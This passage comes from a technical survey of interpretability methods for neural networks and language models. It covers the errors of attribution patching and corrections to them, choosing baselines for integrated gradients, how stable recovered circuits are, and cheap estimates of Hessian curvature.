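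The score can also miss a large error. The logistic function is steep at $x = 0$ but has no curvature there, so the reliability score is 0. Moving $x$ from 0 to −8 changes the output by about −0.5, but attribution patching predicts −2.

When the move is long enough, the correction makes the estimate worse. Moving $x$ from 4 to −12 changes the output by −0.982. The first-order estimate is −0.283, and the corrected estimate is −2.46, which is further off. To fix this, Zhang and Wang split the change into $K$ equal steps and recompute the gradient and curvature at each. With five steps, the estimate is −0.979 for the move to −4 and −1.16 for the move to −12. They prove that the largest possible error shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$ if the curvature varies smoothly along the way. The number of backward passes grows in proportion to $K$.

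### Poor estimates that still recover circuits

Syed and colleagues applied attribution patching to edges, the connections that carry one component's output to a later one. Their method keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores and treats them as the circuit, the part of the network responsible for a task.

They compared the estimates with exact patching in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects. The fitted line had a slope of 0.531, which they took as a sign that attribution patching makes edges look about twice as important as they are. They had direct evidence of this for the outlying edges, where the change in the score levelled off as they gradually moved an activation towards its replacement value, so the initial slope overestimated the total change.

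The slope of 0.531 is weak evidence by itself that the estimates are generally too large, because a weak correlation lowers the slope whichever variable is being predicted. For least-squares lines, the slope for predicting exact effects from estimates and the slope for predicting estimates from exact effects multiply to $R^2$. The second slope is therefore $0.27/0.531 = 0.51$, which by the same reasoning would mean that the estimates are about half as large as they should be. Multiplying every estimate by 0.531 would lower the average squared error, but mostly by shrinking noisy estimates.

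The method still recovered circuits well. Syed and colleagues compared its results on three tasks with circuits that researchers had mapped by hand. It did best on two of the tasks. ACDC, a slower algorithm that tests edges with activation patching and removes those with little effect, did better on the third.

Such a result is possible with an $R^2$ of 0.27 because most edges have almost no effect, and the method only has to separate them from the few that matter. On the IOI task, only six edges outside the known circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. The comparison is also lenient because circuits mapped by hand contain mistakes, as Syed and colleagues acknowledge. In the documentation task, running ACDC on the edges that attribution patching kept gave better results than attribution patching alone.

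### Components that attribution patching misses

If the estimates leave an important component off the shortlist, checking the shortlist with exact patching won't find it. Kramár and colleagues looked for the causes of such misses in Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and built a modified method, AtP*, to reduce them.

One cause is saturated attention. An attention head scores a query from one position in the text against keys from others, and a softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. When a single key changes, its weight is a logistic function of its score, so the example above applies. A head that puts 98% of its weight on one word has a gradient close to zero, even if patching would move nearly all of that weight to other words.

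AtP* recomputes the attention weights exactly with the new query or key, then multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient with respect to them. The linear approximation therefore begins after the softmax. In the logistic example, it would start from the correct change of −0.964. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. On a factual-recall prompt, it removed many of the misses among attention components.

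The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If attribution patching gets the direct effect right but overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, giving −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

To break up such cancellations, AtP* sets the gradient through one layer to zero, recomputes all the estimates, and repeats this for each of the $L$ layers. For each component, it then adds up the absolute values of the $L$ estimates and divides by $L - 1$. In a 12-layer model where the whole indirect effect above passes through one layer, the estimate is 1.00 when that layer is blocked, 0 when the component's own layer is blocked, and 0.01 in the ten other cases. The combined estimate is $1.10/11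 = 0.10$. This equals the true effect only by coincidence, but the component no longer looks negligible. The procedure, which Kramár and colleagues call GradDrop, takes up to $L$ extra backward passes.

To check whether cancellation explained the misses, they divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. For the three worst misses that GradDrop corrected, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The first two ratios are consistent with cancellation. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

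Cancellation depends heavily on the prompt, so GradDrop is less useful when averaging over many prompts. For a set of prompts, Kramár and colleagues recommend using only the attention correction for attention components, and plain attribution patching for neurons. They tested how efficiently each method finds the most important components, but not whether it correctly estimates the size of their effects.

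They also devised a test for what a shortlist has missed. It works as follows:

1. Set aside the top components, 1,024 in their example.
2. Draw many random subsets of all the components, patch every member of a subset at once, and record the total effect.
3. For each component outside the shortlist, subtract the average effect of the subsets without it from the average effect of the subsets with it.
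4. Find the smallest threshold for which a t-test rules out, at a chosen confidence such as 99%, that any of these components has an effect that large.

Each run gives some information about every component, so the test can take much less computation than patching them one at a time. On a set of prompts, it also took substantially less computation than verifying the 1,024 shortlisted components on every pair. The test gives an upper limit on the effect of any component left off the shortlist, assuming that the effects of patched components roughly add up. It bounds only individual effects, so it can't detect two components that matter only when both change.

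### Curvature in the later layers

Recomputing the softmax corrects for a nonlinear function right next to the patched component, but Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from how later layers respond. A neuron's local curvature is the second derivative of its activation function. Its network curvature is the second derivative of the final score with respect to the neuron's input, so it includes the effect of the whole network after the neuron. Across three model families, they found that the network curvature was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and their correlation was only 0.04. Correcting estimates with the local curvature gave errors above 750%.

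They tested the network-wide correction on 14 combinations of model and task. The models came from five families and had 124 million to 9 billion parameters, and each combination used 35 to 280 prompts. The tasks were IOI, factual recall and Greater-Than, in which the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1742 to the year 17" with a later year. The main measure was top-5 error, the average absolute error on the five attention heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. The table shows some of the results.

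| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, Greater-Than | 7.41% | 0.62% | Not reported |
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% |

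The most striking improvement, from 7.41% to 0.62%, is the least well supported. Zhang and Wang omit the other methods for that task because it requires each two-digit number to be a single token, and Gemma's tokenizer splits them. It is unclear why the same problem would not affect the two figures they report.

On Pythia-410M, the patch changes the activations so much that a single correction overshoots, as in the move from 4 to −12. Splitting the change into five steps brings the error below that of attribution patching, but only to 18%. More steps should bring the error towards zero, but it levels off at about 18%.

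Factual recall shows a similar pattern. Zhang and Wang also ran integrated gradients, which averages gradients over points between the two activations, on three of the models. It agreed with the five-step correction to within half a percentage point. Both methods should approach the exact effect, but both were 32% to 64% away from the patching results. Their agreement with each other but not with patching suggests a problem other than curvature, such as a difference in what the estimates and the patching runs measured.

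The correction can change which components make a shortlist. In GPT-2's IOI circuit, one attention head that detects repeated words has an exact effect of 0.765, the seventh largest. Attribution patching estimates its effect at 0.174 and ranks it 27th, so a shortlist of 20 would leave it out. The corrected estimate is 0.404, which moves it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang flag components with a reliability score above 0.3, and this head's score is 1.32.

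At that threshold, the score flagged 40% of all components in Pythia-410M, including 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half. Of the flagged components, 36% had errors that large. Out of 1,000 components, the score would flag about 400, of which 144 would have a serious error, and would miss another 18 serious errors among the remaining 600. The score is therefore better at ruling out serious errors than at identifying them. It did much better on components with larger effects. Among the three quarters of components with the largest exact effects, a component with a serious error had a higher score than one without in more than 97% of random pairings.

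For GPT-2 on IOI, correcting only the flagged components, with a lower threshold of 0.1, gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. On Pythia-410M, correcting everything raised the time per prompt from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds. Zhang and Wang attribute the method's speed on large models to handling all components in the same two backward passes. But a product computed for all components together mixes their interactions into each one's correction. Suppose the score is $xy$ and both activations go from 1 to 2. Patching $x$ alone changes the score by exactly 1, as the gradient predicts, but the joint product would add 0.5. Isolating each component's own curvature requires a separate product for each component, which is more practical for the flagged components than for a whole model.

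### Changing the backward pass

Relevance patching takes as little computation as attribution patching. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for dividing a network's output among its inputs. In practice, this means running an ordinary backward pass but treating parts of some functions as constants.

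The activation function $x\,\sigma(x)$, which many language models use, shows the effect. At $x = 2$ its value is 1.76 and its slope is 1.09. Relevance patching holds $\sigma(2) = 0.88$ fixed and uses that as the slope. If the replacement value is 0, the true change is −1.76. The gradient gives −2.18 and relevance patching gives −1.76. If the replacement value is −2, the true change is −2.00, the gradient gives −4.36 and relevance patching gives −3.52. Relevance patching is closer than the gradient in both cases, but it is accurate only when the replacement is near zero.

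Relevance patching applies a similar rule to layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size. Changing one activation changes the scale for all of them, but relevance patching holds the scale fixed.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and relevance patching with exact patching on 100 IOI prompts for eight models. Each cell shows the two methods' Pearson correlations with exact patching, in that order. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output.

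| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

Relevance patching had the higher correlation in every case except attention outputs in GPT-2 small. The rise from 0.01 to 0.96 for MLP outputs in GPT-2 large is less general than it looks, because a single extreme value can sharply lower a Pearson correlation. In the GPT-2 models, attribution patching does especially badly on the first MLP layer, so the 0.01 may come largely from that layer. These correlations also don't show whether relevance patching gets the sizes of effects right.

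Agreement was much weaker on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested. A researcher also has to choose suitable rules for each architecture, and the correlations come from only one task. On a second task, matching verbs to their subjects, the circuits that relevance patching found in Pythia-70M were about as good as those from integrated gradients with ten steps.

### Single components and whole circuits

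Both patching methods measure what happens when one component changes and the rest of the model responds, so they can miss components that do the same job. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attention head that divides its weight equally between two words carrying the same information. Suppose both words have the value 1 and every other word has the value 0, so the head outputs 1. Suppressing one word moves its weight to the other, and the output stays at 1. Suppressing both reduces the output to 0. The exact individual effects and the gradients are all zero, even though the two words together determine the output.

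Edin and colleagues found this pattern, which they call attention self-repair, in every input they examined, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input. Their method, GIM, changes the backward pass in three ways:

- **Softmax:** it computes the gradient as if attention were spread more evenly, which approximates the effect of changing several attention scores together.
- **Layer normalisation:** it holds the scale fixed, as relevance patching does.
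- **Multiplication:** it halves the gradient where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same activation.

Edin and colleagues chose the amount of spreading in the softmax step based on results with one model on two text-classification datasets, and used the same value for all the others.

The halving rule shows how such a change can add error for a single component. In their example, an activation $X$ enters a product twice, giving $4X \times 5X = 20X^2$. Setting $X$ from 3 to 0 changes the product by −180. The gradient predicts −360, and halving makes it exact. But patching usually replaces an activation with another realistic value rather than zero. If $X$ goes from 3 to 2, the true change is −100. The gradient predicts −120, and halving that gives −60, which is further from the true change.

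Zhang and Wang found that GIM had significantly higher top-5 error than attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On the IOI task with GPT-2, its error was 54.71%, against 18.07% for attribution patching. But in a comparison on Pythia-410M that was not limited to the five most important heads, GIM lowered the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%, so how well it does on single components depends partly on which ones a researcher counts.

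The results are very different for whole circuits. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark keeps only the highest-scoring edges, replaces the activations on the rest, and measures how much of the model's performance the circuit recovers, averaged over many circuit sizes. Higher scores are better. The table combines Edin and colleagues' results with Zhang and Wang's on the same public test data.

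| Method of scoring edges | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| Exact patching, one edge at a time | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| Five-step correction | 2.24 | 1.76 | 1.33 |
| GIM | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 |

GIM produced better circuits than exact patching on both Qwen tasks, so a perfect proxy for individual effects would not have produced the best circuits. In the two-word example, exact patching scores each word 0, so a circuit built from those scores leaves out both words and fails. A method that scores each word 0.5 has a large error on both but keeps them in the circuit.

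These benchmark scores should be read with some caution. They can exceed 1 because the circuit leaves out edges that work against the right answer, so a high score can mean that the circuit outperforms the model it is meant to explain. On a companion measure that penalises any departure from the model's own performance, GIM was only about as good as a version of integrated gradients. The five-step correction should approach exact patching, but it scored 1.33 while exact patching scored 0.85, which suggests that implementation details affect the results.

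It is also unclear how much of GIM's advantage comes from accounting for self-repair. Edin and colleagues tested this on the related problem of finding the input words that matter most to an answer. On one question-answering dataset, they measured how much removing the chosen words reduced Gemma-2-2B's confidence. The score was 0.59 with the full GIM method, 0.53 without the softmax change, and 0.09 without the halving rule.

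Edin and colleagues note that whether to estimate individual or joint effects depends on the causal question. A developer who plans to suppress one head needs an accurate estimate of that head's effect, while one who wants to find everything that supports a behaviour needs a method that also detects redundant components.

### Direct contributions in reward models

A component's direct contribution takes even less computation than a gradient, because it leaves out the later layers. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared direct contributions with activation patching in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training as a stand-in for human preferences. A reward model's final step is a weighted sum, so its output divides exactly into one contribution from each attention and MLP layer.

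Nadaf studied two 32-layer reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. Ranked by direct contribution, the last MLP layer was among the top ten components for at least 192 of 200 answer pairs in every setting Nadaf reported. Patching ranked the components differently. For a pair of answers that differed in helpfulness, the last three MLP layers in Skywork had the largest direct contributions of any MLP layers, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 reward points. The first two MLP layers and the first attention layer had the largest patching effects of any components, at 30.31, 11.53 and 6.09.

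The rank correlation between the two measures, averaged over helpfulness, correctness and safety, was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. Patching all 64 components took about half an hour per pair, and Nadaf used only one pair for each quality. The direct ranking is therefore well supported, but the correlations could be quite different on other pairs.

Some disagreement is unavoidable because early layers act mostly through later ones, and a direct contribution leaves out these indirect effects. Nadaf concludes that linear attribution does not predict causal importance, but the experiment does not test attribution patching, whose gradients pass through the later layers.

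Skywork's scores for the preferred and rejected answers differed by 6.4 points on average in the helpfulness pairs, but patching the first MLP layer changed the score by 30.31. The two answers contain different words at each position, so swapping an early layer's activations between them probably put the model in a state that neither answer would produce. Patching effects measured in such a state are themselves weak evidence about how the model scores ordinary answers.

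## Choosing a baseline for attribution

Activation patching measures an activation's contribution as the difference between two runs, so the result depends on what replaces that activation. Setting it to zero is a different experiment from replacing it with the activation from another prompt.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's reading is 0 and the baseline is also 0, the attribution method assigns the reading no importance, even though a blood sugar of 0 would be fatal.

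### What each baseline measures

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the common baselines: a fixed point such as zero, the average of the data, random samples from the data, and a reference suited to the type of input. For language models, that reference is usually a contrasting prompt.

| Baseline | Extra computation | What the contribution measures |
|---|---|---|
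| Zero | None | The effect of switching the component off or blanking the input |
| Dataset average | One pass over a sample of the data, reusable for every prompt | The effect of this input's departure from the average |
| One contrasting input | One forward pass per prompt, plus the work of writing the pair | How much of the difference between the two inputs passes through the component |
| Average over many sampled inputs | At least one more pass per sample | The effect of this value compared with the values that usually occur |

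A baseline of zero may be far from any activation the model normally produces. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out that the average activation may never occur either. For example, a feature that is always −1 or 1 can have an average of 0. A contrasting prompt gives realistic activations, but the attribution misses whatever the two prompts share. If they differ only in a name, a head that responds to the rest of the sentence gets a score near zero, even if the model needs that head.

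### Integrated gradients and completeness

Integrated gradients divides the difference in output between an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$ among the individual features. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the contribution of feature $i$ as

$$\text{IG}_i(x, x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

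The method moves all the features together in a straight line from the baseline to their actual values. It averages each feature's gradient along the way and multiplies it by the distance the feature moved. Adding up the contributions gives the integral of the output's rate of change along the line, which is the total change:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x, x') = f(x) - f(x')$$

Completeness means that the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline. It holds for any baseline. Suppose a model computes $f = 2x_1 + x_2$ and the input is $(3, 4)$, so the output is 10. With a baseline of zero, the contributions are 6 and 4, which add up to 10. If the baseline is instead the dataset average, say $(2, 1)$, where the output is 5, the contributions are 2 and 3, which add up to $10 - 5 = 5$. The two baselines rank the features differently,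 and both rankings are correct, because the first feature adds more to the output but the second is further above its average.

Attributions depend on the path from the baseline to the input as well as on the baseline itself. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$, integrated gradients follows a straight line and gives all the credit to $x_1$. Changing one feature at a time and averaging over both orders gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these results somewhat subjective.

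To avoid relying on a single baseline, Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, average over baselines drawn from a dataset $D$. Their method, expected gradients, is

$$\text{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

With expected gradients, the contributions add up to $f(x)$ minus the average output over the baselines, as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) also shows. This generally differs from the total you get by using the average input as a single baseline. For $f = x^2$, an input of 2 and equally likely baselines of −1 and 1, expected gradients gives $4 - 1 = 3$, while using the average baseline of 0 gives $4 - 0 = 4$.

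Each sample uses a new baseline and a new point on the line, so it takes only one gradient. Running integrated gradients separately for every baseline takes far more computation. Zhang and Wang estimate that applying it to the components of a model with at least eight billion parameters takes about 25 GPU-days per task, so ten baselines would take about 250.

Influence scores also have a baseline, but it is implicit. *Integrated Influence* (Yang, Gu and Sun, 2025) shows that with squared error, the baseline is a dataset in which the model's own predictions replace the labels. An example that the model fits perfectly therefore gets an influence score of zero, even if the model's predictions for similar inputs depend on it.

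### Why a correct sum doesn't validate the baseline

A computer approximates the integral by averaging gradients at $m$ points. In the earlier logistic example, moving $x$ from −4 to 4 raises the output by 0.964. With evenly spaced points that include the input, the estimate is 0.141 for one point, 1.071 for two and 0.955 for four. Using more points reduces the error. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to approximate the integral within 5%, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation model. They recommend checking that the contributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$ and adding points if they don't.

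This check cannot detect an unsuitable baseline, because the same $x'$ appears on both sides. In the two-feature example, both sets of contributions pass it exactly. The model is linear, so a single gradient gives the exact integral, and more computation would not change either set. Attribution patching, with or without its second-order correction, has the same limitation because it estimates the effect of one particular replacement.

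The check can also miss sampling error. If a researcher draws three baselines and compares the sum with the average output for those three, the two can match perfectly even though another three baselines would give different contributions. Comparing the sum with the average output for a much larger sample is a better test and needs only forward passes, but errors in individual contributions can still cancel in the sum.

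### Early evidence from images

Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image as the baseline for image classifiers, since it contains no objects. But *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows that this gives black pixels no importance, even when they are part of the object, as in a picture of a killer whale. A blurred copy of the image avoids this but favours fine detail, because smooth areas hardly change when blurred. Random noise can match some pixels by chance, which is a reason to average over several noise images.

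Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with integrated gradients on 18 measures, using synthetic data, and found that expected gradients did better on 17, typically by about 2%. They report this as highly significant, but their statistical test treats the measures as independent, and all 18 come from similar tests on the same kind of data.

The differences can be much larger on photographs. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) scored attributions for 500 ImageNet images by how much the prediction changed as the highlighted pixels were added or removed. Integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a zero image, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy. The paper's own method, which follows a different path, scored best with the zero image (0.345) and worst with the blurred copy (0.314).

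These scores cannot show which baseline is right, because removing a pixel means replacing it with something. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin et al., 2025) tested more than 15 attribution methods by replacing the most important pixels and measuring how far the prediction fell. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the replacement. The paper proves that this happens even in a linear model. Integrated gradients is among the best methods for that model if the test sets pixels to zero, but plain gradients are best if the test adds random noise. None of the existing replacements they tested both removed the pixels' information and kept the images similar to the training data.

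### Baselines for language models

Text has no obvious equivalent of a black image. Sundararajan and colleagues used zero embeddings, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that this works poorly in large language models because, near the zero end of the path, the result comes mostly from attention sinks, which are tokens that attract attention regardless of their content. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem by using a model trained to fill in masked words. Its mask token already represents missing information, but models that predict the next token don't have one.

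*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses activations from a contrasting prompt as the baseline for internal components. It cites earlier work that advises against using zero, because setting a component to zero can break a model even when the component is unimportant. That work also advises against using average activations, but Hanna and colleagues expected these to give results similar to those from a contrasting prompt.

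Their method, EAP-IG, combines attribution patching on edges with integrated gradients. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the token embeddings of the original and contrasting prompts, $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on each, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$. With $m = 1$, this is ordinary attribution patching. The embeddings move in a straight line but the activations inside the model generally don't, so the scores need not add up to the change in loss, even with many steps.

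Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges. Attribution patching failed on subject-verb agreement, where its circuits were useless at sizes up to several hundred edges, partly because it scored the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer too low. EAP-IG found that edge. On IOI, however, EAP-IG's circuits levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits from exact patching exceeded 80%. EAP-IG scores had a Pearson correlation above 0.8 with exact patching scores on every task, but their average error was barely smaller than that of attribution patching.

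In the three tasks where they varied the number of steps, any number above two gave similarly good circuits, and they settled on five. They suggest that so few steps may be enough because choosing edges doesn't require accurate scores, or because two similar prompts are closer together than a photograph and a black image.

### How much the circuits vary

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured how much EAP-IG circuits change with the prompts and settings. It used the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 20 edges each that share 14 have an index of 0.54.

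They first drew 100 random resamples of each dataset and found a circuit for each resample. The average index between circuits was 0.561. It was 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts, but the paraphrasing test covered fewer tasks. On the five combinations of model and task that all three tests covered, the averages were 0.43 for resamples, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts.

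Resampling changed the circuits more than new data did, which is odd because a new dataset of the same size should vary about as much. The datasets probably differed in some other way. On IOI, circuits for Llama-3.2-1B disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts in the resampling test, but on only 15% in the test with new datasets. Some of the instability may therefore come from circuits that didn't capture the behaviour to begin with.

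Part of the variation across prompts is in the exact effects. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect was often about half its mean, while the standard deviation of attribution patching estimates often exceeded the mean.

Méloux and colleagues also varied the replacement activation. The table shows the Jaccard index, calculated from their results, between the circuit found using contrasting prompts and the circuit found using an average activation. A position-specific average uses a separate value for each position in the prompt.

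| Model and task | Dataset average | Position-specific average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, IOI | Not reported | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, verb agreement | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Greater-Than | 0.57 | Not reported |

The results partly support Hanna and colleagues' expectation. Even the overlap of 0.57 is a smaller disagreement than it looks, because the circuit found with the average has 28 edges, including all 16 found with the contrasting prompts. Méloux and colleagues tried zero as the replacement in only one case, where every replacement gave the same single edge, so their results don't show whether using zero is harmful.

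They highlight a much lower index, 0.086, for Greater-Than in the Instruct model. It comes from comparing circuits that differ in both the replacement and the method of combining scores across prompts (sum or median). The circuit sizes imply that switching from the sum to the median, with contrasting prompts in both cases, gives an index of at most 0.13, so the method of combining scores explains most of the difference.

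A further test on GPT-2 small used a contrasting input made by adding random noise to the embeddings. The circuit changed with the amplitude of the noise, and the overlap between circuits varied most at an amplitude of about 0.2. A researcher who uses noise as the baseline therefore has to justify the amplitude as well.

### Testing a cheap baseline against an average

Suppose a researcher wants a shortlist of the 20 most important attention heads and hopes to use the dataset average instead of many sampled activations. They could test this as follows:

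1. Choose a set of prompts and a population of baselines, such as other prompts with the same structure. Decide in advance how much disagreement is acceptable, such as two heads out of 20, and set a limit on the number of baselines.
2. Score every head with the dataset average. Exact patching avoids integration error. With integrated gradients, add steps until the contributions sum correctly and the shortlist stops changing.
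3. Draw 20 baselines at random, score every head against each one by the same method, and average the scores over the baselines.
4. Split the baselines into two random halves and compare their shortlists. If they differ by more than the acceptable amount, draw 20 more baselines and repeat, up to the limit.
5. Once the halves agree, compare the shortlist from the dataset average with the one from all the sampled baselines. Compare the sizes of the scores too if they matter for the decision.

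The number of baselines needed depends on how much the scores vary across baselines. If a head's standard deviation is half its mean, 25 baselines give a standard error of 10% of the mean, and 100 give 5%. If the standard deviation equals the mean, a standard error of 10% takes 100 baselines.

If the shortlists from the two halves share 19 heads and the dataset-average shortlist also shares 19 with the full-sample shortlist, the researcher can use the dataset average for these prompts. If the dataset-average shortlist shares only 12, sampling error is too small to explain the gap, and drawing more baselines won't close it. The researcher should either keep sampling baselines for new prompts or describe the results as contributions relative to the dataset average. Exact patching also requires a baseline, so it can't show which shortlist is right. If the halves still disagree at the limit,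 the test is inconclusive.

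## Cheap measures of loss curvature

The Hessian makes influence scores hard to compute, but researchers also measure curvature to learn whether a training run is close to instability, how complex a solution the model has found, and whether training has entered a new stage.

### The exact quantities

Training stability depends on the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, often called the sharpness. Suppose the loss along one direction is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda w^2$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ changes $w$ to $(1 - \eta\lambda)w$, so if $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$, each step overshoots the minimum and lands further away. At a step size of 0.02, the threshold is 100. In many networks, the sharpness rises during training until it reaches this threshold (progressive sharpening) and then hovers around it (the edge of stability).

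The trace of the Hessian is the sum of its eigenvalues, so it measures total curvature. Researchers have used both the trace and the largest eigenvalue as measures of complexity, on the idea that a solution in a flat region doesn't need very precise parameters. But both can change when the model's behaviour doesn't. In the earlier network, whose output is $w_1 w_2$ and whose target is 1, the settings $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ compute the same function, but the trace and the largest eigenvalue are both 2 at the first setting and about 100 at the second.

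The local learning coefficient avoids this problem. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it by the volume $V(\epsilon)$ of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. Apart from a logarithmic factor that sometimes appears,

$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

as $\epsilon$ shrinks, and the exponent $\lambda$ is the coefficient. For the loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the region is a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so the coefficient is 1. In general, it is $d/2$ if the loss has positive curvature in all $d$ directions. For $w_1^2 w_2^4$ it is only $1/4$, because much more of the space has low loss. A lower coefficient means a simpler solution, in the sense that singling it out takes less information. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, cite several studies in which changes in the estimated coefficient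 during training corresponded to qualitative changes in a model's behaviour.

### Estimating eigenvalues and the trace

A researcher can multiply the Hessian $H$ by a vector $v$ without writing $H$ down, by computing the gradient $g$, taking its inner product with $v$, and differentiating the result. *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods* (Fernandez, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) notes that the time and memory this takes grow only linearly with the number of parameters.

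Power iteration uses this product to find the eigenvalue of $H$ with the largest absolute value, which can be negative. It starts from a random vector $v$, multiplies it by $H$, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. The component along that eigenvalue's eigenvector grows fastest, so $v$ turns towards the eigenvector and $v^{\top}Hv$ approaches the eigenvalue. For the two-weight network at $(1, 1)$ with a target of 0, the Hessian has 1s on the diagonal, 2s elsewhere, and eigenvalues of 3 and −1. Starting from $(1, 0)$ gives estimates of 1, 2.60, 2.95 and 2.99.

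Lanczos iteration uses the same products more efficiently. It combines all the vectors, not just the latest, into a small matrix whose eigenvalues approximate the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $H$. In the example, it is exact after two products because two vectors span the whole space.

Fernandez and colleagues wanted many more eigenvectors of the Hessian than researchers usually compute, so they multiplied the Hessian by random vectors and reconstructed its leading eigenvectors from the results. For a network with 7,030 parameters, they could also compute the exact eigenvectors. The exact and approximate eigenvectors gave similar values for the overlap between the high-curvature directions and the largest parameters. They then used the approximation on a network with over 11 million parameters, where they had no exact result to compare it with.

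Hutchinson's method estimates the trace. It draws a vector $v$ whose entries are 1 or −1 at random and computes

$$v^{\top} H v = \sum_i H_{ii} + \sum_{i \neq j} H_{ij} v_i v_j$$

The second sum is zero on average, which leaves the trace. Averaging over $m$ independent vectors gives an estimate with variance

$$\frac{2}{m}\sum_{i \neq j} H_{ij}^2$$

In the example, the vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ give 6, and $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ give −2. The average is 2, which is the trace. The variance for one vector is $2 \times (4 + 4) = 16$, so the standard deviation is 4. Averaging over 100 vectors reduces it to 0.4, and averaging over 10,000 reduces it to 0.04.

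The number of vectors needed depends on the spread of the eigenvalues. If the entries of $v$ are normally distributed, the variance of the estimate is $\tfrac{2}{m}\sum_i \lambda_i^2$. With 1,000 eigenvalues of 1, the estimate from a single vector has a standard deviation of about 4.5% of the trace. If one eigenvalue accounts for nearly the whole trace, the standard deviation is about 141% of the trace.

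### Random and systematic error

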